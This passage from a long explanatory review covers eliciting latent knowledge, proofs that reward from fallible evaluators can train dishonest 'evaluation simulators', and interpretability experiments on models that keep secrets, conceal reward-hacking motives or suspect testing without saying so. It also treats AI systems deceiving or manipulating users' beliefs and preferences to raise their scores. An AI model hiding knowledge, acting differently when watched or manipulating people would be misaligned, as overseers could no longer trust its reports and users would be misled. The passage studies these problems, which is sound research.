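Another idea is to favor reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. Two possible futures could produce identical videos even though the diamond is safe in one and a thief has hacked the camera in the other. The human simulator would have to give the same answer for both, while the direct translator would give different answers.

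A dishonest reporter can meet this test by using the predictor's state as a random seed, the starting number from which a program generates apparently random choices. Suppose a person who saw the video would be 95% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter answers "safe" for 95% of the internal states that go with that video and "stolen" for the other 5%, chosen arbitrarily. Its answers vary, but they are unrelated to whether a thief has stolen the diamond.

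Some entrants tried to fix this by rewarding the reporter only if another AI could use its answers, for instance to reconstruct the predictor's state. Random-looking answers would be much less useful for that. But the reporter could hide a code in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. The Alignment Research Center thought the more elaborate versions of this counterexample required an extra pessimistic assumption, and gave prizes to proposals that only those versions could defeat.

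### Truthful answers and honest answers

All of these arguments are informal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the problem using causal graphs and proves two theorems about it.

Their main example is an AI that answers questions about the weather using a report of measurements such as temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Its developers see the same report, so they can reward correct answers about those measurements. They also want to know whether the sun was shining, which the report doesn't record. The AI may be able to infer this, because sunshine affects the temperature. But the developers can't check the answer, so the reward can't depend directly on the sunshine.

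Friedl and colleagues distinguish two things the developers might want. An answer is *truthful* if it is true. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the AI itself considers most probable:

P_AI(Y = answer | what the AI observes) ≥ P_AI(Y = y | what the AI observes) for every possible value y.

A football referee whose linesmen are right 99% of the time will sometimes trust a wrong report and make an honest mistake for lack of information. A referee who wrongly believes that the linesmen have taken bribes, and so ignores their accurate reports, will sometimes make an honest mistake too, because of a bad model of the world.

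Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, honest answers and truthful answers are the same for an AI that is capable enough and whose observations determine the answer. Rewarding true answers therefore seems to offer a way to train honesty without access to an AI's beliefs. The theorems show what can go wrong when the reward comes from a fallible evaluator.

### The two theorems

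An agent is *robustly capable* in a set of situations if it follows the policy that earns the highest training reward in each of them. An *evaluation simulator* is an agent that gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider correct. The human simulator is an example, but the evaluator can also be a program.

An evaluator makes a *learnable mistake* when the AI's best guess about the evaluator's verdict differs from its best guess about the truth. The first theorem is that if the evaluator makes such mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator and therefore dishonest.

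Suppose the evaluator of the weather AI assumes that every dry day was sunny. The AI has learned that the sun shines on only 30% of cold, dry days. On such a day, its honest answer is "not sunny", which gets a reward of 0, while "sunny" gets 1, so an AI that maximizes reward has to answer "sunny".

Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect. If the evaluator can see the sky but records the wrong verdict 10% of the time, "not sunny" scores 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66 on average and "sunny" scores 0.34, so the honest answer still scores higher.

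The second theorem assumes perfect feedback during training. For example, an AI might learn to judge whether computer code is correct by training on an engineer's labels, all of which are accurate. Its goal could be to say whether the code is correct or to say what the engineer would say. Both goals fit the training equally well, because the same answers are best for both as long as the engineer makes no mistakes.

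Outside training, the AI may see code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice, and the two goals then require different answers. But an agent with the second goal was also optimal throughout training, so if the training method could produce any agent that is optimal in training, it could produce this one.

### How far the theorems reach

The second theorem covers only training strategies that are *indifferent* between robustly capable agents. Friedl and colleagues define this to mean that, for all the developers know, training might produce any of these agents. Given that premise, the proof mainly has to show that an evaluation simulator would be optimal in training, and the rest follows almost immediately. The premise also implies that training might produce an honest agent.

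The theorem therefore shows that honesty is not guaranteed, which is a much weaker claim than that honesty is unlikely. The theorem would still be true if 99 training runs in 100 produced an honest agent.

The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, claiming that no strategy based on feedback about behavior alone can produce an honest agent with certainty. Such feedback can't distinguish between two networks that behave identically on the training data. But training can find one of them far more easily than the other, so it might still reliably favor the honest one. The theorem rules out being sure of this based on good feedback alone.

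The first theorem is stronger because it implies that every robustly capable agent will be dishonest. This result depends on two strict definitions. An agent is dishonest if it answers even one kind of question dishonestly, and it is robustly capable only if it gets all the available reward. A real model might ignore a rare mistake in its labels and stay honest, losing a little reward. Christiano and colleagues similarly expect that a training method that favored the direct translator with perfect data would still favor it with a small enough number of errors. The first theorem is therefore more worrying for common, systematic mistakes than for occasional ones.

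Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the AI divide the world into the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of them. The second theorem is just as strong a warning under these assumptions, because it shows that the problem arises even when the AI has a counterpart for everything people ask about. Without shared variables, it may not even be clear what an honest answer would be.

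Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty would be too coarse for the vault. A reporter that thinks the diamond is 51% likely to be safe gives the same honest answer, "yes", as one that is 99% sure. People would need the probabilities to compare plans by expected utility. Friedl and colleagues chose single answers because language models usually make plain assertions.

### What remains open

The theorems do not rule out methods that make training favor the honest agent. One possibility is to influence how a model generalizes. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under oversight of varying quality and conditions the model on that quality. The aim is that, when people later use the model, it will draw on its knowledge of what an ideal evaluator would want.

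Some prize entrants proposed training a model on a series of increasingly careful evaluators, in the hope that it would extrapolate to the truth. The Alignment Research Center replied that the model might instead learn to imitate an evaluator somewhat better than any in the series but still fallible. Labeling each example with the evaluator's quality prevents this, but the model might then treat a request for perfect quality as a mistake in the data, since no evaluator it learned from was perfect. Experiments are needed to find out whether models do this.

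The other possibility is to look inside the model, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback based on its internals as future work. But a part of the network that becomes active when the diamond is present might represent "a person would think the diamond is present" rather than the diamond's presence. Christiano and colleagues point out that researchers who read a network's internals would need a way to tell the two apart, just as designers who train a reporter do.

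Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes a method that doesn't require a reporter. Researchers start with cases in which the diamond appears on camera because it is in the vault. They look for an explanation of how the network's computation leads it to predict a diamond on camera in those cases. For each new plan, they check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction.

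Normally, the picture of the diamond stays the same because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps in a perfect fake between two frames, the picture also stays the same, but only because the thief copied the diamond's appearance. The check would flag the swap even if nobody could see a difference. It might also flag harmless but unfamiliar events. It also requires a precise account of what counts as an explanation, which the Alignment Research Center did not yet have when it proposed the method in 2022.

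The center is still pursuing this approach. In 2021 Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in every case. In *Returning to ARC*, written on rejoining the center as its director in 2026, Christiano says that researchers have "only very crude tools to control how models generalize." The center plans to find explanations of how a network produces its behavior and use them to predict, for example, when a model tells the truth only because it believes it is in training. Christiano thinks such explanations very likely exist, but that finding them is less likely than not to be practical, and gives the center about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

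## Experiments in recovering what a model knows

Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback on behavior alone can't guarantee honest answers, but only experiments can show how much of a model's knowledge people can recover in practice. To tell a direct translator from a human simulator, experimenters need a question that they can answer and the evaluator can't. Most researchers plant a fact in the model for this purpose. A few look for facts that the model learned on its own and that they can confirm with outside records.

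### Early probes and benchmarks

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes while it processes text. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, trained probes to find truth without labels. The probe gives a probability p⁺ to a statement and p⁻ to its negation, and training minimizes

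(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

This is small when the two probabilities add up to 1 and the probe is confident.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that such probes could fail on simple variations, such as negated statements. They also objected that properties other than truth fit the formula. A probe that gives 0.95 to whatever most people believe, and 0.05 to its negation, scores an excellent 0.0025 whether or not they are right. Such a probe would be a human simulator, and the original tests could not have exposed it because they used questions whose answers people already knew.

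In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on prompts without the name still worked on prompts that included it. The best type of probe recovered 89% of the lost ability to distinguish true statements from false ones, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on.

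*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, by Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, presents a text version of the vault. Each example includes several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When all of them are positive, a detector must classify whether the outcome occurred or the measurements were faked. A human simulator would label every such case a success, so the benchmark can distinguish the two reporters. Some detection methods beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets, but none was perfect.

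### Models that keep a secret

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they know it.

| Setting | The secret | Where the model gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo | A word, such as "gold", that the model hints at but never says | Fine-tuning on conversations that never contain the word |
| Side constraint | An extra instruction, such as to reply in Polish | The prompt, in Base64, a code that turns text into a string of letters and digits |
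| User gender | Whether the user is a man or a woman | Fine-tuning on answers that suit only one gender |

A smaller language model, the auditor, then had to guess the secret. When the auditor asked for it directly, the audited model usually refused, and the refusal revealed nothing about the secret.

The most effective method was *prefilling*, which means writing the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is", and letting the model continue. Prefilling, and a variant in which the model writes the user's next message, succeeded more than 90% of the time in the side-constraint and gender settings. No method worked well on direct questions in the Taboo setting, where fine-tuning had strongly suppressed one English word. Prefilling worked better there when used to elicit the word in another language.

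Methods that read activations also helped recover the side constraint and the user's gender, though less than prefilling did. When a model refuses a direct question, it can do so without using its secret, which leaves nothing in the activations for these methods to find.

The side-constraint setting is the closest of the three to the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The auditor can see all the evidence but can't understand it, because Cywiński and colleagues deliberately chose an auditor that can't decode Base64. A reporter that simulated this auditor would therefore be unable to report the encoded instruction.

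Planting a secret can also make it too easy to find. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the Taboo and gender models without mixing in unrelated conversations. Activation-reading methods then worked unrealistically well on Taboo, because traces of the secret appeared in everything the model processed. They trained the later models on at least ten times as much unrelated data as secret-related data.

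### Rewarding a model for confessing

Prefilling extracts a secret from a model that has learned to keep it. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, rewarded disclosure instead. After OpenAI's GPT-5-Thinking answered a request, they asked it for a separate report on whether it had followed its instructions. They rewarded the report only for honesty, and that reward did not affect the one for the answer, so the model lost no reward by admitting a fault.

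Researchers tested a model for inventing facts, ignoring instructions, scheming and exploiting flaws in its reward. In its reports, the model often admitted faults that its answers had hidden, and training made the reports modestly more honest. The researchers designed the tests to bring out faults the model already had.

However, the reward still comes from a judge, and a false denial earns full reward if the judge can't distinguish it from a true one. Joglekar and colleagues rely on confession being the easiest way to score well, and their evidence for this is strongest for flagrant misconduct. Tests of this kind can include only faults that a grader can identify, so they can't show what the model would report about a fault that nobody could find.

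### Asking one model about another's activations

In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them in ordinary language. The training set had about a million examples with known answers, such as whether a review was positive or which words came just before the activations, and none of the examples used activations from a model with a secret.

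The oracles still did better on the secret-keeping models than earlier methods that read activations. They identified the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best of those methods, and scored 59% versus 52% on the side constraint.

An oracle could do well on some tests by *text inversion*, which means working out what text the model was given and answering from that. To rule this out, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then showed them only a name and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favorite food. The oracle was right about 14% of the time for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. When asked directly, the open models answered correctly more than 80% of the time. The oracle also tended to guess when it couldn't recover a fact.

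*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes work by Li and colleagues, who found that existing benchmarks for such tools can be solved from the transcript alone, and that the tools' output often reflects their own knowledge rather than that of the model under study. A tool that answers from its own knowledge is neither a direct translator nor a human simulator, and a test that checks only whether answers are true would not detect the problem.

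### Explanations that must reproduce the activation

Activation oracles need training questions with known answers. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) avoid this need in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* by training two copies of a model together. A *verbalizer* turns an activation h into a few short paragraphs of text, and a *reconstructor* produces a guess ĥ at h from that text alone. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², the squared distance between them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains that accurate reconstruction serves as the measure of a good explanation because nobody can check an explanation against the model's thoughts.

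The quality of the reconstruction is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This reward doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the answer, which removes the most direct incentive to simulate a person, but it doesn't require explanations to be true either. The verbalizer can earn reward by quoting the input, and it may add inferences that the activation doesn't contain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many false claims about the input, at a rate that stayed roughly flat during training. Explanations were more reliable about broad themes than about details. For a passage about Korean royal records, an explanation might get the dynasty right but name a source that the passage never mentions.

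They used the method to look for cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested but didn't write this down. They read explanations at 50 random points in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of them referred to a test. This flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. It also flagged 2 of 50 real coding conversations, both of which were about designing evaluations.

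Nobody knows what the model believed, so this experiment has no ground truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether the measure changed as expected. It generally fell when they rewrote prompts to look more realistic. It also rose when they pushed the model's activations toward awareness of being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts this as evidence that some internal state tracks the difference between evaluation and deployment.

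This evidence is weaker than showing what the model believed. A more realistic prompt would also look less like a test to a human reader, so a human simulator would pass the rewriting check. Changing the activations directly is a better check because the prompt stays the same, though the verbalizer may only be reporting what the researchers put in.

A second experiment did have ground truth, because it used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on fake documents about the biases of reward models, then trained to exploit those biases and conceal that it was doing so. Auditing agents that used the autoencoder could discover this motive without seeing any of the model's training data. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the same model, so it might have relied on what it had already learned from the documents.

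Tests on Taboo models, which keep a word secret, answer that worry. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied verbalizers made for four original models to twelve Taboo versions of those models. The verbalizers had never learned the secret words, but their explanations contained the right word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues gave the verbalizer the difference between a Taboo model's activations and those of its original, and recovered the word for most models.

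### Knowledge that nobody planted

In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tested facts that a model had learned for itself. Knowing who wrote a text and when helps predict its next word, so a language model may pick up such clues without learning to report them. Bazzani and Mossing gave blog posts, old books and English essays to Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and asked it for the blogger's age group, the book's period and the essayist's native language, all of which the collections record.

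The experiment used 32 wordings of each question. For almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Qwen had learned the relevant patterns unaided, and the correct answers came from outside records, so this test is much closer to the real problem than recovering a planted word is. But Claude Opus 4.8, reading only the text, was far more accurate than Qwen was with either input. The experiment therefore recovered facts that a weak model reports badly but a stronger available evaluator can infer from the text. The verbalizer may also have done some of the inference.

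Bazzani and Mossing also built 62 clerical tasks that a broken tool made impossible, and kept the cases in which Qwen reliably invented a result without saying so. Explanations of the invented passages sometimes revealed the deception, with phrases such as "mock license records". Explanations wrongly indicated deception in only about 1% of honest transcripts. The results varied too much between training runs to show which version of the method was best.

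All the tracked scores rose during the first 100 of 500 training rounds, but then some stalled or declined. The explanations became worse at revealing a book's period and the hidden steps behind answers to math problems, even as reconstruction kept improving. This is Goodhart's law again, with reconstruction as the measure and useful explanation as the goal. Bazzani and Mossing also tried rewarding claims that a judge could verify. When they did this throughout training, the explanations made fewer false claims mainly by becoming vague, so they limited this reward to a short final phase.

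Reading out why a model did something may be harder than reading out a fact. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, collected odd behavior that nobody had planted and tested its causes by editing the prompt. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 responses. Renaming the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b" cut this to 1 of 30, so the names had caused the error.

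An AI agent then saw a transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the behavior. Some agents could also use activation oracles, natural language autoencoders or *sparse autoencoders*, which break an activation down into a list of learned features. None of these tools improved the predictions. The autoencoders' explanations usually mentioned both the cause and the behavior, but they stated that one led to the other for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behavior.

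Karvonen and colleagues suggest why the same tools do well on planted secrets. The word "moon" stands out in a Taboo model's activations because nothing in the prompt relates to the moon, whereas the cause of natural behavior is usually already in the prompt and doesn't stand out. Results on planted secrets therefore probably overstate how well these tools would work on a model without a planted secret. The negative result concerns only the causes of behavior, so a tool that can't explain why a model acted could still reveal that the model knows a diamond is missing.

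The need for such tools is growing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people or automated monitors to check. Anthropic already runs monitors that use tools to translate activations into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet trust them as the main safeguard.

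## Corrupting beliefs and changing preferences

A tool that read out everything Ana's carer knows would tell her whether her father is ill, but it would not protect her from a carer that persuades her to stop minding. Over months of conversation, the carer might convince her that her father's health is no longer her concern. It could then send her accurate pictures showing that he is sick, and she would not worry.

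This is *preference change*, altering the valuer's preferences so that the existing facts satisfy them better. Staging smiles is *belief corruption*, which makes the valuer's beliefs less accurate without changing their preferences.

### Two ways to raise expected utility

Ana's expected utility is Σ P(L) U(L), summed over the possible states of her father's health. Let P₀ and U₀ be her beliefs and utility function before the carer acts, and P₁ and U₁ her beliefs and utility function afterwards. The change in her expected utility is

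Σ P₁U₁ − Σ P₀U₀ = Σ (P₁ − P₀) U₀ + Σ P₁ (U₁ − U₀).

The sum containing P₁ − P₀ is the effect of her new beliefs, measured by her old preferences. The sum containing U₁ − U₀ is the effect of her new preferences.

With no picture, Ana thinks her father is well with probability 0.7 and expects a utility of 7. A staged smile raises the probability to 0.95 and her expected utility by 2.5 points, entirely by changing her beliefs. Now suppose the carer has persuaded her to value her father's illness at 10, as highly as his health, and sends an honest picture without a smile. The probability that he is well falls to 0.1, which lowers her expected utility by 6 points under her old preferences, but her new preferences add 0.9 × 10 = 9 points. Her expected utility is now 10, and her belief is more accurate than it was with no picture.

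### Whose beliefs and whose preferences

Designers who score the carer by Σ P(L) U(L) must decide which P and which U to use. P could be Ana's beliefs after the carer has acted, or the carer's own beliefs. U could be Ana's current utility function or her later one.

The table gives the average scores of three policies. "Treat" means treating Ana's father and sending honest pictures. "Stage" means staging smiles without treating him. "Persuade" means persuading Ana not to mind, then sending honest pictures without treating him. The carer's own probabilities are accurate. Bold type marks the winning policy.

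| | Ana's present utility | Ana's later utility |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana's later beliefs** | Treat 7.8, **stage 9.5**, persuade 5.25 | Treat 7.8, stage 9.5, **persuade 10** |
| **The carer's own beliefs** | **Treat 8**, stage 5, persuade 5 | Treat 8, stage 5, **persuade 10** |

Using Ana's present utility removes the direct reward for changing her preferences, because her new preferences no longer count. But if the score still depends on her beliefs, staging smiles scores highest. If the score depends on the carer's beliefs instead, staging no longer helps, because the carer knows that the smiles are fake, but persuasion still scores highest if Ana's later utility is used. Of the four combinations, only the carer's beliefs with Ana's present utility lead the carer to treat her father. Everitt and colleagues combine similar safeguards to stop an agent from tampering with its own reward.

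The score of 10 for persuasion depends on an assumption about scale. If Ana stopped minding by coming to value health and illness equally at 0, persuasion would score 0 and the carer would avoid it. We can't tell from her choices which number is right, because adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change what a person chooses. The incentive to change preferences therefore depends on how designers compare a person's utility at different times. Using a satisfaction rating out of ten involves such a comparison, even if nobody chose it deliberately, and someone who minds nothing may well give a ten.

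### Reasons to manipulate that remain

Even a carer that uses its own beliefs and Ana's present utility may have reasons to manipulate her, because what she thinks and wants affects what she does. Suppose the treatment is unpleasant, and Ana would stop it if she knew about it. The true score is 8 if the carer hides the treatment and 5 if it tells her, so the carer gains by deceiving her even though its score doesn't refer to her beliefs. If her father recovers faster when she visits, the carer could also try to bring her home by exaggerating his illness or encouraging her to care less about her job.

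Ana's present utility may include a wish not to be deceived, but this protects her only if the wish is strong enough. If she values honesty about the treatment at two points, the carer still gains one point by hiding it.

The carer may also have a motive to keep Ana's preferences as they are. If she will give it new instructions later, and it plans for this, any change in what she wants threatens its current goal. Everitt and colleagues show that, under three assumptions, an agent's only motive to influence a reward function stored in a machine is to preserve it. One assumption is that the function is *private*, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. A person's preferences are never private in this sense, because people act on them.

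### Testing for an incentive with a diagram

Everitt and colleagues use *causal influence diagrams*, which are causal graphs with decision and utility variables, to find what an agent might have an incentive to control. Suppose the agent could choose its decision's effect on a variable X separately from the decision's other effects. If this choice would matter to its utility under every optimal policy, the agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on X. They prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a directed path from the decision to the utility that passes through X.

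Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. Posts affect the user's opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may earn more reward by making the user's opinions more extreme and their clicks easier to predict. If the reward is instead the number of clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, changing those opinions can't increase the reward, so the system has no incentive to change them.

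When Ana's beliefs set the carer's score, one path is:

carer's action → picture → Ana's belief → score

Scoring by the carer's own beliefs removes the last arrow. But a longer path remains:

carer's action → picture → Ana's belief → Ana's decision → father's health → score

This is the path behind the hidden treatment. A similar path runs through her preferences, since they also affect her decisions.

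The test can rule out an incentive but can't establish one, because an arrow means only that one variable may depend on another. It also doesn't measure an incentive's strength. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a similar test for intention by proving that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if that outcome lies on a path from its decision to its utility. Even without such a path, an agent may change people's beliefs or preferences as a side effect.

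The rocks-and-diamonds designs assume that the user's wishes stay fixed. One way to study belief corruption is to let the user's intended reward function change in response to the agent's actions, and treat that change as a change in the user's beliefs. An agent that treats the user's wishes as a hidden variable then loses some of its protection, because it can now alter those wishes and may gain by making them easier to satisfy.

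An agent that judges plans by its current reward function, and expects the user to correct that function, may gain by keeping the user ignorant. Suppose Ana has told the carer to keep costs down, but would change that instruction if she learned that her father was getting worse. The carer can protect its current goal by hiding his decline. An agent that plans as though its reward function will never change has no such incentive.

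These incentives are real, but the model merges belief corruption with preference change. Ana might keep the old instruction because she doesn't know that her father is declining, or because she knows and no longer cares. The diagram represents both cases as the same intended reward function.

### Which of a person's preferences should count?

In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask which preferences an AI should serve when it can influence them. In their model, a person moves between *cognitive states*, each with its own reward function. A cognitive state includes anything that affects how the person evaluates the AI's actions, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions.

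In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob initially rates seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates seeing them at 100 and being left alone at −100. An AI that maximizes the total of Bob's ratings, each based on his preferences at that step, would convert him over three steps, because showing him the theories totals −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 and leaving him alone totals 30. Over two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so it would leave him alone.

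A short planning horizon doesn't always help, though. A recommender that optimizes only for the next step will show clickbait, which gains attention now but loses the user's trust later.

Using the person's initial preferences can also go wrong. If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one. Another character, Derek, wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that serves his initial preferences encourages him to become a poet and keeps him at it even though he now rates every step at −10. Here the present-utility rule leads the AI to change Derek's preferences, because the change comes with the outcome he first wanted.

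Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a flaw in each:

| Whose evaluations count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Converts Bob, given at least three steps |
| The person's at the end | Converts Bob even in one step |
| The person's at the start | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one, and makes Derek a poet |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out improving on how preferences would naturally develop, and still makes Derek a poet |
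| The person's at each moment, if preferences develop as they would without the AI | Often permits only inaction |
| The person's at each moment, looking one step ahead | Chooses clickbait |
| A single set that the designers choose | Requires a contested moral judgment |
| All of them, each preferring the result to inaction | Often permits only inaction |

They doubt that any general formula could do better. To show why, they keep the numbers from Bob's case and change the story. Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but after exercising she is glad she did and wants more nudges. Many people would approve of the trainer and object to converting Bob, but any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike.

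The argument works against rules of that kind. But conspiracy theories are usually false, so Bob's conversion is at least partly belief corruption, while Diana may have no false beliefs. The model's numbers leave out this difference because the model combines beliefs and preferences in one cognitive state. In an appendix, Carroll and colleagues agree that a change in beliefs should generally not count as a change in the reward function, and suggest that an AI could evaluate outcomes using correct beliefs rather than the user's. That would help with Bob but not with Derek, who can know all the facts about a poet's life and still change what he wants.

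### Inferring preferences from behavior

To use Ana's present utility, an AI would usually have to infer it from what she does. Stuart Armstrong's *Heroin model* shows how this can fail even when an AI treats a person's preferences as a historical fact that it can't change.

The AI can force heroin on someone or leave them alone. If it forces heroin on them, they desperately seek more, and if it doesn't, they moderately avoid it. The AI assumes people are rational. It starts out fairly sure that people dislike heroin, so it leaves them alone. Then it learns exactly how people behave in both cases. Only a compound utility function explains all of this behavior, with the person strongly wanting heroin if the AI has forced it on them and mildly wanting to avoid it otherwise. The AI takes the strong desire as evidence of higher utility, so it forces heroin on them.

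This AI assumes that people are rational, so it interprets an addict's craving as a preference the person had all along. As a result, a better understanding of human behavior makes the AI worse. The assumption of rationality is its only real mistake, and no observation can correct it, because any behavior is consistent with some compound utility function.

One reader objected that the person's behavior would be the same if the heroin half of the function were 1,000 points lower, since the AI alone decides whether to force heroin on them, but the AI would then leave them alone. Armstrong accepts that the example therefore needs a rule for comparing the two halves. The same problem of scale affects the score of 10 for persuading Ana. The objection shows that the bad result isn't inevitable, but an AI that avoided it would be safe only because its designers happened to choose a suitable scale.

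Behavior also depends on both beliefs and preferences, so the same action can have different explanations. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and think that the can contains it. The ambiguity can also be about how strong a belief or preference is. Suppose Ana flies home whenever the probability that her father is ill, multiplied by how much his illness matters to her, exceeds the cost of the trip. A probability of 0.3 and a weight of 10 give the same product as a probability of 0.6 and a weight of 5. An observer who saw only her travel could not tell whether the carer had changed her beliefs, her preferences or both. Asking her how likely her father is to be ill would help if she answered accurately.

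### Means and ends

True information often changes what people want. Suppose flu is worth −10 to someone who believes a vaccine cuts their risk from 20% to 5%. The vaccine is then worth (0.20 − 0.05) × 10 = 1.5 to them. If they learn that it cuts the risk only to 18%, it is worth 0.2, and they may no longer want it, even though they dislike flu as much as before. *Preference change* should therefore refer only to changes in *basic* preferences, which are for things a person wants as ends rather than as means. Otherwise, telling someone any useful fact would count as an attempt to change their preferences.

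This definition is hard to apply because common methods for learning rewards don't separate means from ends. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study learned rewards that mix r, which measures what a person wants for its own sake, with V, which measures how much future reward the person can expect from each situation:

learned reward = (1 − β) r + βV,

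up to a constant and a change of scale. Here β, between 0 and 1, is the degree of mixing. When people judge short episodes partly by where they lead, and a system reads the judgments as if they were about immediate reward, V gets into the result. In one idealized case, the system learns V alone.

Even a little mixing can be disastrous. In their example, an agent starts in an ordinary state worth 0. Each time it tries to leave, it has a small chance, say 1 in 100, of reaching an intermediate state worth −1. From there it can move to a goal worth a lot, say 200, and then it returns to the start. The best policy keeps repeating this cycle and averages about 1.95 per step. But with β at only 2%, the learned reward for staying in the intermediate state exceeds that average, so the agent stays there forever and gets −1 per step, the worst possible result.

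A similar failure occurred in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and then stayed at the top.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem where valuable goals are hard to revisit and intermediate steps are easy to repeat. Their result also matters for the present-utility rule, because a carer that learns Ana's "present utility" from her choices may mistake her false beliefs about treatment for things she wants for their own sake. Holding that utility function constant would preserve the mistakes, and later evidence could not correct them.

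### Counsel and manipulation

Even if basic preferences were clearly separated, designers would have to decide which ways of changing them are acceptable. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a common distinction between manipulation, which influences someone without their full awareness or understanding, and rational persuasion, which uses honest, rational arguments to bring them to beliefs they authentically endorse. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) similarly defines manipulation by its process, which subverts a person's reasoning, and treats deception as the special case of deliberately causing false beliefs.

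These definitions still allow the carer to give Ana arguments for worrying less about her father in order to avoid the work of treating him, as long as the arguments are sincere and well reasoned.

In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, Byrnes (2026) doubts that there is a principled line between good counsel and manipulation. Byrnes suggests that people draw the line by imagining the will as something that causes actions but has no causes itself. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, people trace the act back to Bob's will. But every desire has earlier causes, and the better an AI can predict how those causes shape a person, the less use it has for the idea of an independent will.

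Byrnes also reviews possible replacements for this intuition. An AI could avoid moving people's wants away from what they would have been if it had done nothing, but this would penalize telling people plain facts as well as brainwashing them. It could compare their wants with what they would conclude after ideal reflection, but such reflection may have no definite result, and nobody knows how to train an AI to aim for it.

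The AI could instead be indifferent to what people end up wanting. Byrnes considers this close to the ordinary meaning of not manipulating someone, but thinks it would make the AI useless for its most important work. A teacher explaining something new and difficult has to care whether the student understands it, and what the student comes to believe affects what they want.

Another candidate is Abram Demski's idea of *Vingean agency*, which defines a system as an agent if an observer can predict its results better than its actions. This definition doesn't depend on whose goals the system serves, so someone brainwashed into wanting as many paperclips as possible would still count as an agent if they pursued them by clever and surprising means.

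A reader replied that deception can be described without a theory of free will. One party communicates falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give another false beliefs, then benefits when the other acts on those beliefs. Other readers pointed out that many cases of manipulation are clear, and that people could tell an AI not to do anything they would consider manipulative and to ask about borderline cases. Byrnes worries that an AI with its own goals could gradually shift the standards people use to judge it.

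The reader's definition of deception seems sound, and it works because it refers to *incorrect* beliefs. Nobody has an equally clear way to call a basic preference incorrect. Byrnes's argument is therefore much stronger for preference change than for belief corruption.

### Why the distinction is worth keeping

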